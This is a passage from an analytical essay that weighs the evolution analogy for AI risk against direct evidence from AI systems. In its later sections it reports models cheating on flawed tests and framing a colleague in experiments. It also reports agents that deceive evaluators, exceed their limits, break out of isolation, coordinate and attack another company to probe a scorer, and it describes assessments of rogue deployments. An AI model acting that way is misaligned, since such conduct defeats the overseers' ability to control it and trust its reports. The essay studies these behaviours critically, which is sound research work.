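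### Proxy goals without a sharp left turn

The four steps lead to the proxy-goal premise. The sharp left turn is a separate claim that a system's abilities will suddenly advance beyond whatever alignment it had. Either claim could be true without the other. AI systems might all have slightly wrong goals but improve so gradually that engineers notice and correct those goals. Or a system's abilities might jump while its goals stay much as its designers intended. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, although people who tell the story of the apes usually infer both from it.

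Hubinger and colleagues use the story only to support the claim that training produces proxy goals, and they give it little weight. In a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy" and "to some extent, an existence proof", and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Their main reasons for expecting proxy goals come from how training works. Suppose that in training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system whose goal is light and a system whose goal is pressing the button will behave identically, so engineers who look only at behaviour can't tell which one they have.

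Proxies also save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain takes much less computation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training in a complicated environment might favour proxies for the same reason.

They also describe a cause of human proxy goals that AI training lacks. Natural selection shapes the brain only indirectly, through DNA, and early humans couldn't learn about DNA by looking around. To care about fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of genetics, which would be hard to encode in a genome. Engineers adjust a network's weights directly, and a language model can read about what people want.

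### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, bases his argument on differences of this kind. Natural selection changes the genes that govern how brains learn, but each animal must learn for itself. Pope says that when the animal dies, everything it has learned is lost. Selection then changes the species' genes slightly, and the next generation starts learning from scratch.

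This wastes a huge amount of learning. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Once culture let humans pass on what they had learned, some of that learning began to accumulate. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived into the next generation, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, human abilities grew rapidly because people overcame a limit on passing learning between generations, and no general law of optimization is needed to explain that growth.

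AI developers don't have this bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of starting millions of small learners and deleting them. Pope says that to repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to build an inner learning process whose training signal didn't include human goals, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Researchers have tried milder versions. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process than on the outer one, and researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

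He compares evolution to a car company called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. When worried engineers at another company investigate, they find that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and use landmines as hubcaps. The engineers can learn practically nothing about their own cars from this.

Later in 2023, in a debate with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Pope restated the objection as a claim about probabilities. Let $L$ be the claim that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns, and let $E$ be the fact that humans went through one. He takes Soares to be assuming that

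$$P(E \mid L) \approx 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(E \mid \neg L) \approx 0$$

If so, human history would be extremely strong evidence for $L$. Pope replies that $P(E \mid \neg L)$ is also about 1, because the bottleneck and its removal would have produced the same history without any general law. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the history leaves the odds on $L$ roughly unchanged.

Pope makes a parallel argument about proxy goals. A person learns throughout life, from rewards and from failed predictions, so a modern human is a new training run on different data, and we shouldn't be surprised that she behaves differently from someone born 50,000 years ago. This challenges the common claim that evolution "trained" humans in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" them in the modern one, where their behaviour went wrong.

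This explains why modern people differ from their ancestors, but not why the ancestors didn't pursue fitness either. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post from January 2026, offers an explanation. It claims that a genome plainly cannot specify an animal that reliably grows up to want something highly abstract, whatever its environment. If that is right, people would have ended up with proxy goals even if AI training had no tendency to produce them, so the likelihood ratio for proxy goals is also close to 1.

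Pope thinks AI abilities could take off quickly if AI systems contributed to AI research or looked for training data that gave them new skills. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the human case, and people can study them by experimenting on current systems.

### Two causal graphs

People often respond to this objection by revising the analogy, for example by comparing evolution to the programmers instead of the training algorithm. Pope gives a general answer to these revisions using causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects.

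He would draw one causal graph for human evolution and another for AI development, use what happened to humans to revise our beliefs about the causes in the evolution graph, and carry a revision over to the AI graph only where the two share a cause. One shared cause is that a stronger optimizer that runs for longer makes more progress. In the AI graph this predicts that current trends will continue, while in the evolution graph it combines with the sudden accumulation of culture to predict an explosion.

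So we can choose settings for the shared causes that would be entirely harmless in AI and still predict what happened to humans. Human history therefore gives us no reason to reject those settings. When Pope applies this reasoning, he gets only obvious lessons, such as that human-level intelligence is possible and that retraining a system from scratch on different data will change how it behaves.

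### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz objected that even the space clowns would be informative. If a company had dominated the car market while using landmines as hubcaps, he argued, we should trust all companies a little less to notice obvious dangers. Pope answered that this assumes the clowns and other carmakers share causes, and he denies that evolution and AI do.

In his more interesting reply, Mowshowitz imagines that civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains, and that people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He says it would be crazy not to change our expectations about AI in that case, so what actually happened must be evidence too. Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible. Seeing it would contradict nearly all his models of how optimization works, and he can't say what he would then believe about AI.

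Mowshowitz is right that the evidence must count for something if the opposite outcome would have changed our minds. But it may count for very little, because our present confidence has to equal the average of what we would believe after each outcome, weighted by how probable the outcomes were:

$$P(L) = P(E)\,P(L \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(L \mid \neg E)$$

Suppose someone gave $L$ a probability of 50% before considering human history, and would lower it to 10% on learning that humans had developed slowly. If she thought the slow history had a 30% chance, learning the real history should raise her probability to 67%. If she agreed with Pope and gave the slow history only a 1% chance, it should rise to 50.4%. So both men could be reasoning correctly from their own assumptions, and they disagree about how improbable the slow history was.

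It may not have been as improbable as Pope thinks. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit complained that Pope's account misleads readers about evolutionary history. Other animals have some culture. Young chimpanzees, for instance, learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, but chimpanzee culture never developed into a civilization. Something else made human culture accumulate, and until we know what it was, we shouldn't be almost certain that the accumulation had to happen the way it did.

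Mowshowitz's counterfactual also changes both how fast civilization develops and whether people pursue fitness. The first change is relevant to whether abilities jump, and the second to whether training produces proxy goals. It is easy to imagine one change without the other.

Mowshowitz conceded that if the human outcome was inevitable for known reasons, people should discuss those reasons instead of citing evolution. But he added that without an example, most people don't find the mechanisms obvious and would think the speaker was making a giant leap. That is a good reason to tell newcomers the evolution story, but it doesn't increase the likelihood ratio.

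### Did natural selection fail?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, rejects the assumption, shared by everyone cited so far, that humans are a case of misalignment, and argues that they are a spectacular success. By number of gene copies, he says, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. He also argues that if intelligence usually made creatures stop reproducing, we should find traces of clever species that died out this way, such as ruined cities built by early elephants. We don't, although Cannell admits a selection effect, because we wouldn't be here to look if our own ancestors had failed.

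A commenter replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. A gene that helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours will spread, even if every copy makes the whole species slightly less fertile and the species dies out as a result. By this measure humans do badly, since many people knowingly have fewer children than they could.

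The commenter seems to be right about the biology, at least for selection within a species, where most selection happens. Cannell answers that the choice of measure doesn't affect his argument, because humans score above zero on any reasonable measure, and people fear that AI will score zero. His answer is fair but limited. A designer who got the human result would have creatures that ignored her purpose but, until recently, served it extremely well. That success may not last, since women in most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to keep the population stable.

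What the book's own examples show also depends on the measure. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that in rich countries a craving for sugar leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility, so sucralose helps people reproduce successfully. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that people may care about passing on some of their traits but not about their genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that natural selection favours the spread of traits, not of particular molecules, so a person who wants grandchildren like herself wants more or less what selection favours.

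AI developers can say whether a system meets their purposes, but natural selection has no purpose that could settle these disputes. It is therefore hard to say whether human evolution was a success or a failure, and an analogy to a case with a disputed outcome is weak evidence.

### A designer in place of natural selection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training for us to learn much from it beyond existence proofs. He tries to repair the analogy by imagining a designer, a demigod called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a learning brain and innate drives such as hunger and pain aversion. She tests them in Africa, where they do well, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

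When Ev comes back, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, using hormonal contraception, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. They still don't want genetic fitness for its own sake. If they did, Byrnes says, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. People surprise Ev because they keep having ideas and building on the good ones, which gives them options that didn't exist when she tested them.

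In Byrnes's analogy, Ev corresponds to the programmers, and learning within a lifetime corresponds to AI training. This avoids Pope's complaint that natural selection and AI training work on different things. The analogy also doesn't depend on a one-time escape from a bottleneck, since Byrnes expects Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years. He restores the expectation that a system which keeps learning on its own will come to want things its designers didn't foresee. He doesn't claim the change has to be sudden, and would bet on something more gradual than a single training run.

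Ev is a fictional demigod, so any evidence has to come from the behaviour of real people, which would have surprised anyone trying to predict it from their innate drives. But Ev went away for 100,000 years, while developers can test, inspect and correct their systems. Byrnes calls this difference important, though he thinks it would protect us less once AI systems could work things out for themselves without people checking each step. In January 2025, he thought public models mostly lacked that ability. A commenter adds that Ev specified very little, whereas developers can give a model millions of stories about how people felt, along with court judgments and libraries of moral philosophy.

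### Brain reward and human values

Without the demigod, Byrnes's comparison is between the brain's reward signals and the values a person learns during one lifetime. Pope also prefers this source case to evolution, though he says being more informative than evolution is "a stupidly low bar". One commenter under *The Evolution Argument Sucks* explains that this case is closer to AI because brains and language models both start out partly random, learn by prediction and reinforcement, and take in a great deal of language.

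Human learning gives reasons for both concern and optimism. Byrnes says he doesn't want to take cocaine, even though it would set off his reward system. In general, people come to value things that brought reward, such as friends and good food, more than the reward signal itself. One could count this as inner misalignment, because the learned goal differs from the training signal, but that difference can be desirable. Parents who praise a child for being kind hope that she will learn to care about kindness, not about praise, and they often succeed. Similarly, a developer who rewards helpfulness might get a system that wants to help. But the system might instead come to want something else that went with the reward, such as seeming helpful, much as some children learn to be kind only when an adult is watching.

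Byrnes finds the longer trend less encouraging. Over the centuries people have invented things that satisfy their drives more and more directly, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl. He worries that an AI system with enough time and technology would do the same with whatever drives its developers gave it.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, each time choosing the tamest. Within a few decades many of the foxes whined for attention and licked people's hands. Selection for friendly behaviour had produced animals that seem genuinely friendly. The experiment doesn't test what would happen if the foxes became cleverer than the breeders.

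| | Natural selection | Brain reward | Fox breeding | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | genes | connections in one brain | genes | weights of one network |
| What steers the change | reproduction | rewards and failed predictions | the breeder's choices | scores that engineers define |
| Who can correct mistakes | nobody | parents and teachers, to some extent | the breeder, every generation | engineers, unless the system evades them |
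| Result | people rarely pursue fitness | people value much of what brought reward | tame foxes | in dispute |

The comparable cases here disagree, unlike most of the birds that Davies's traveller knew, and they also differ in how closely they resemble AI training. Brain reward has the advantage of billions of instances, but they all involve human brains, so they are more like many birds of one species, the shreeble, than like many species.

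If the comparison with natural selection had a good record of predicting ordinary facts about neural networks, that would be a reason to trust it about goals. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* collects possible examples. One of those it lists as more tenuous compares the fossil record, where long periods of stability are followed by rapid change, with networks that suddenly begin to generalize long after they have memorized their training examples. So far, there doesn't seem to be a good record of such predictions.

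### Competition among AI systems

People sometimes confuse the evolution analogy with a separate argument, that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. If companies and users copy the systems that earn most or spread most easily, systems that protect their own survival may become more common, whatever goals they had after training. *Evolution is dumb and slow right* stresses that this kind of evolution is a physical process and isn't confined to the code a computer runs. The argument requires AI systems to vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how often people copy them. If those conditions hold, it applies to AI directly and doesn't need human evolution as a source case.

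### Applying the checklist

For proxy goals, the obvious bridging premise is the proxy-goal premise itself. Anyone who accepts it can apply it directly to AI, so the analogy with human evolution is redundant. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to relying on this premise. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book, they say that love and friendship evolved because of features of natural selection that AI training lacks. They therefore don't expect AI systems to turn out kind just because humans often did, but they still expect the general pattern, that you don't get what you train for, to carry over. These views are consistent, but if most of the details don't carry over, the argument about AI depends almost entirely on belief in the general pattern.

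A weaker bridging premise is that whatever gave humans proxy goals is also present in AI training. With this premise, we do have to look at human history to find the cause, and we find several. Two are missing from AI training, namely the limited information that DNA can carry between generations and the need for each person to start learning afresh. Another, that selection acts on behaviour and not directly on goals, is present, but we already knew that from how engineers train AI.

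The analogy still provides an existence proof, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* agrees that a process that selects by some criterion can produce things with goals other than meeting that criterion. In the comments, a reader describes evolution as one piece of evidence for an abstract argument that doesn't mention it. That argument is that a good score in training doesn't reveal how the system achieves it, so we can't confidently predict what the system will do elsewhere.

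Invented numbers can illustrate how much an existence proof is worth. Suppose a listener gives 10% to the view that training always produces the intended goal, 50% to the view that it usually does, and 40% to the view that it usually doesn't. Suppose also that the human case would be impossible on the first view, 90% likely on the second, because of causes specific to evolution, and certain on the third. The listener should then raise the probability of the third view from 40% to 47%. More than half of this increase comes from ruling out the first view. Most people who have used a computer probably never held that view, so they have less to learn from the human case.

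The weakest bridging premise in the sharp left turn argument is that whatever caused human abilities to outpace human alignment will also be present in AI development. The premise is false if Pope has identified the cause correctly, but if Byrnes is right, a future system capable of open-ended learning without supervision would make it true. Either way, settling the question requires looking at how AI systems learn.

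The evolution analogy and the theoretical argument both rely on the point that training rewards behaviour without determining the goals behind it. The analogy supports the claim that proxy goals are possible, and weakly supports the claim that they are common. It assumes that AI training is more like natural selection than like selective breeding or a child's upbringing, and that developers won't correct the result in time. Carlsmith's report already uses evolution as an example, so a reader who based her estimate of the risk on that report shouldn't raise it again on hearing that humans use contraception despite having evolved under selection for reproduction.

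The sharp left turn also overlaps with the species analogy. To show that human abilities jumped, Soares points out that people with machines outdo every other animal in speed, altitude and carrying capacity. The same jump put people in charge of the gorillas' forests, so someone who hears both arguments has heard about one event, the rise of humans, twice.

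## Whether evidence from AI systems replaces the analogies

Before there were capable AI systems to examine, evidence about how they might behave had to come from elsewhere. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that in 2005 a comparison with evolution could reasonably have been part of a best guess about AI. It objects to the comparison itself, and also to people still relying on it now that they can observe what training does to real systems.

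The post illustrates the complaint with wars. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for guessing about the next one. But nobody should infer from this that the war in Ukraine has had fewer than a million, because even rough reports from Ukraine are a much better guide than the average war.

### Screening off

One piece of evidence screens off another if, once we know the first, the other makes no further difference. For a claim $H$, direct evidence $D$ and an analogy $A$, this means

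$$P(H \mid D, A) = P(H \mid D)$$

In the factory example, the morning paper's copy of the wire report screened off the evening paper's copy, so reading the second after the first added no evidence. Screening off differs from redundancy, because an analogy that is later screened off can be informative until better evidence arrives.

In practice it is usually a matter of degree. Suppose past wars suggest 100,000 casualties, give or take a factor of ten, while reports from the war itself suggest 1.2 million, give or take about 25%. A standard way to combine two such estimates is to average their logarithms, giving more weight to the less uncertain one:

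$$\log \hat{x} = w \log x_A + (1-w)\log x_D, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_D^2}$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_D$ are the estimates from past wars and from the reports, and each $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the corresponding estimate on the logarithmic scale. Past wars get a weight of 1%, and the combined estimate is 1.17 million. If the reports were also uncertain by a factor of ten, past wars would get half the weight, and the estimate would fall to about 350,000.

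According to the post, direct evidence about AI is far better than the analogy, even where that evidence is poor. This is clearly right about current systems, but the case for catastrophe concerns later, more capable ones. Today's experiments are early evidence and may not show how those later systems will behave.

Evidence from AI systems can quickly become outdated. The post's author recalls expecting in 2015 that any AI system that behaved intelligently would have obvious goals, as intelligent animals do. Language models then learned to hold intelligent conversations with little sign of pursuing anything, which was a good reason to stop relying on the comparison with animals. But by July 2026 OpenAI was testing a model it called "highly persistent", so what was true of early chatbots may not be true of later models.

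### Do trained systems pursue what their designers intended?

Researchers can now look for proxy goals in AI systems instead of inferring them from humans' use of contraception. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the task.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained four openly available language models on programming problems. They deliberately left flaws in the tests so that a program could pass without solving the problem. In one version, the instructions described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. In another, the models had already learned about the flaws from roughly 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts. For comparison, the researchers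 repeated the training with the flaws removed.

All four models learned to cheat in most runs of the version where they were told not to. In the version with invented documents, both models from one family learned to cheat and neither model from the other family did.

The researchers then tested whether the cheating had spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. In the four runs where models had learned to cheat from the documents, the overall rate of misaligned behaviour was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate ranged from 15% to 65%. On general questions about alignment, the rate was never above 7.5%. Even the 12.8% is hard to interpret, because the comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, the largest model became less misaligned.

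Rewarding these models for cheating sometimes made them behave badly in situations unrelated to programming, but usually it didn't. We couldn't have learned this from human evolution, because it is a single outcome. Repeated training runs with a control group can help us tell whether training usually works or usually fails.

Reward hacking also differs from the human case. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and people came to want other things, whereas the models that cheated did what their training rewarded, more faithfully than a designer would like. Their human equivalent would be someone who bid his life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Cheating is a clear case of a proxy goal if "what the system was optimized for" means the working program that a designer wanted, but hardly one if it means the score. The difference affects the remedy, because better tests would stop a system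 that wants a high score from cheating on them but might do nothing about a system that wants something else. A model that frames a colleague, when no test had rewarded doing so, is closer to what the evolution analogy predicts.

When Golechha and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, training still produced cheating, but the model's written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. This should worry people who hope to catch bad goals by reading that reasoning.

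In preliminary experiments reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that discussed an AI system's tendency to cheat, but contained no demonstrations, could increase or decrease how much the model cheated. Natural selection could not shape our ancestors' goals by describing them, so human evolution offers no evidence about this method.

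Training also gives developers much of what they want. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to check. A system only weakly directed at its assigned task would be unlikely to manage this. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them to finish, or to appear to have finished. These failures seem most common when a task is hard to complete honestly.

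### Cheating as a problem for measurement

Cheating can make it hard to find out what a system is able to do. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

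| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It also thinks the wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't depend only on the model's goals.

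METR found the visible cheating reassuring because if OpenAI could detect and report these faults, it could probably detect worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in cheating is ambiguous because better goals and better concealment would both produce it, so on its own it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how the developer had brought the rate down, which METR says requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

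### What the agents in July were after

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Most of the agents never joined in, but many may not have seen the messages.

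According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They soon had an illegitimate way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. The attack seems to have been mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

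This fits a goal of passing the test much better than a goal of finding real security flaws, the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. It also shows that the agents were working towards their own mistaken idea of what would earn a pass. METR warns that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even so, its evidence about what these systems pursue is far more direct than anything we can learn from early humans. Once we have such evidence, the evolution analogy adds little support for the proxy-goal premise.

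### Abilities that bear on influence

The species and conquest analogies are about getting power. Persuasion is one ability that helps people get it, and researchers can compare AI systems with very good human persuaders.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, people rated how far they agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a chat about a non-political topic. Persuaders from the general public shifted opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, who included four world champions and had about eight paid hours to prepare, shifted them by 8.3 points, and AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more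 than the elite debaters did.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters improved slightly, but the AI remained 4.1 points ahead. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with these limits. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

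In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

This is good evidence that AI systems can outdo people at something that matters for power, but it offers limited support for the premise that *intelligence* gives power, because the advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of text quickly. That is closer to the route to power by numbers that Bales and colleagues describe than to outwitting people through greater intelligence.

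Persuading people in a study is also far short of controlling a society. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Participants had signed up for a paid study, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Anyone who wanted to rule by persuasion would need to reach people who hadn't signed up, keep reaching them, and compete with rivals who had similar systems. The AI also argued for whatever the researchers told it to, so in politics the influence might go to the campaign that used it or the company that supplied it.

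In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR looked more directly at whether AI systems could escape human control. It assessed whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it robust. The agents were much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at programming. Kokotajlo credits Cortés and Pizarro with skills close to those first three, so the conquistador analogy fit the AI systems of early 2026 poorly.

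That conclusion may already be out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second assessment for August to October 2026. The July incident also bears on Grace's guess that AI systems would coordinate better than people. More than 50 agents joined the unauthorised discussion within a few hours, and one that joined about ten hours after the discussion began later assigned work to many of the others. Together they achieved things that METR thinks none could have achieved alone. But they put all this effort into satisfying a check that OpenAI apparently hadn't included in the scorer.

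### Were the agents seeking power?

In July, the agents gained access that nobody had given them, recruited others and tried to hide what they were doing. Carlsmith defines power broadly enough to include all of these. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

A commenter on the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that.

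The commenter's explanation of the agents' motives seems plausible, and METR's finding about the scorer supports it. But the instrumental convergence thesis has never required agents to value power for its own sake. If agents with an ordinary task will break into another company's systems because it might help, they are behaving as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The explanation is a better objection to the claim that such agents would also try to keep power over people, because an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has less reason to hold on to its access afterwards.

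Some agents risked their own success by running experiments to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit the simple explanation very well. METR notes that some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had less to lose. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help.

Before the incident, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The attack in July was egregious, but its purpose seems to have been short-term. So the direct evidence now supports the claim that capable agents will sometimes grab power that helps with a task, but not yet what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It would be useful to observe what agents do with unauthorised access once they have passed the test.

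### What a test would have to contain

Nobody can safely test by experiment whether an extremely powerful AI system would kill everyone, so Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what properties a simplified model would need to be informative. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal people might give an AI system would lead to human extinction if the system pursued it far enough, but take no position on whether it is true.

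They explain their method with a rocket. Alice says that her rocket will land on the Moon, and Bob says that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle their disagreement, however accurate it is in other ways. In the same way, a model of extinction risk has to include whatever the argument for the risk depends on. They list five conditions:

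- People must have designed or chosen the model to be a reasonably accurate picture of the thing in question. Chess is a good model of the game of chess but a bad one of a war between two medieval kingdoms.
- Things that matter to people, such as happiness or harm, can't be basic parts of the model. If an agent has one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm", the difficulty of specifying what people want has vanished.
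- The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Some possible outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be at least one way around restrictions. The agent might work through others who respond flexibly, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of its surroundings, or exploit something its designers didn't know about.

A rigorous theoretical analysis would also require a model in which experts can find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal. The real world meets the five conditions but fails this requirement. Simple games and toy problems often allow such proofs but leave out most of what the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets all five conditions would be too complicated to analyse. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which would increase the risk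 if the risk is real. They conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger exists.

Tests on present systems have different limitations. The programming exercises contained no outcome that could represent extinction. The July incident reached the real world and involved other agents and an unforeseen way around the restrictions, but its agents were far from the unlimited optimizers that Kovarik and colleagues imagine. A model's good behavior in a sealed test is therefore little evidence of what a much more capable model would do with more options. Kovarik and colleagues' conditions also concern the most extreme optimization, which may be unachievable, so a test that doesn't meet them isn't a reason to expect catastrophe.

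Because the theoretical argument has five premises, researchers can use AI systems to study each part of the problem separately. For example, they can use programming exercises to find out whether rewarding a system for one thing leads it to pursue another, without modeling human extinction.

### Only the past shows outcomes on this scale

No experiment on a language model has ended with a whole population losing control of its future, but some historical events have. A defender of the analogies could therefore argue that history is our only evidence of how this happens.

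The example of wars supports this reply. Casualty reports from the first week are direct evidence, but they are a poor guide to whether a war will kill thousands or millions, so at that stage it helps to know how earlier wars turned out.

But wars are a large class, and people broadly agree on what belongs in it, which isn't true of takeovers by a more capable kind of agent. The takeover cases also tend to fail the accuracy condition, because people usually pick gorillas and Aztecs because of what happened to them. In Hesse's table, the scale of the outcome belongs in the row for the conclusion. It is what we want to predict about AI, so we can't also count it as a similarity that supports the prediction.

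The past cases also do not quite reach the scale in question, because humanity as a whole has never lost control. Human beings were still in charge after every conquest. The Neanderthals did disappear completely, but they might have disappeared even if modern humans had held no advantage over them.

The defender's reply is partly right, because direct evidence hasn't yet made the conquest analogy redundant on how an advantage turns into lasting control. The Spaniards in Mexico began as a small part of a coalition and ended up ruling their allies. Neither a 14-minute conversation about politics nor a test of hacking ability can show how that happens. Researchers could get more relevant evidence without waiting for a takeover, for example by studying organisations that have handed decisions to AI systems and later tried to take them back.

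## How much weight to add when arguments share a premise

Suppose Nadia has now thought about the theoretical argument and wants to work out how much Tom's analogies, such as the one about gorillas, should change her estimate of the risk. She reduces the argument's five premises to two. The first, Power, is that AI systems will be able to gain power over humans, and she gives it a probability of 50%. The second, Goals, is that their goals will lead them to take that power and use it disastrously, and she gives it 40%. She treats the two as independent and thinks catastrophe requires both, so her starting estimate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk or of how good any real analogy is.

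### An analogy for one premise

Tom offers an analogy that bears only on Power. Nadia gives it a likelihood ratio of 3, so her odds on Power go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Goals stays at 40%, so her probability of catastrophe rises from 20% to 30%.

It is tempting to skip a step and apply the ratio of 3 directly to catastrophe. Her odds on catastrophe would then go from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. This is a mistake, because the analogy can't distinguish a catastrophe from a future in which AI systems could take over but don't want to. Nadia thinks such harmless futures are fairly likely. They account for 30 of the 80 percentage points that she gives to there being no catastrophe, and the past would look just as Tom describes it in all of them. If his case has probability $3x$ when Power is true and $x$ when it is false, its average probability without a catastrophe is

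$$\frac{30 \times 3x + 50 \times x}{80} = 1.75x$$

The likelihood ratio for catastrophe itself is therefore 3 divided by 1.75, or about 1.71. Multiplying odds of 1:4 by 1.71 gives odds of about 0.43, or a probability of 30%, as before.

This mistake produces a larger error with each added analogy. Two independent analogies on Power, each with a ratio of 3, raise Power to 90% and catastrophe to 36%, whereas applying both ratios directly to catastrophe would give 69%. Analogies on Power alone can't raise Nadia's probability of catastrophe above 40%, because even if she were certain that AI systems could take over, she would still give only 40% to their having the goals to do it. She would learn more from an analogy about those goals. With one analogy on Power and one on Goals, again with ratios of 3, Power rises to 75%, Goals to 67%, and catastrophe to 50%.

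An analogy also adds less for someone the theory has already convinced. If abstract reasoning had put Power at 95%, Nadia would have started with a 38% probability of catastrophe. Tom's analogy would then raise Power to just over 98% and catastrophe to only 39%.

An argument with more premises usually has a lower ceiling. In Carlsmith's chain, certainty about the premise closest to Power would raise the total from about 5% to only about 13%, because his other premises would still be as uncertain as before.

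Treating Power and Goals as independent is a simplification, since AI systems have more reason to seek power if it is easy to get. Suppose Nadia gives Goals a probability of 50% if Power is true and 30% if it is false. Her overall probability for Goals is still 40%, but her probability of catastrophe now starts at 25%, rises to 37.5% after one analogy that supports Power, and has a ceiling of 50%. In general, the ceiling is the probability that all the other premises are true, given that the premise the analogy supports is true.

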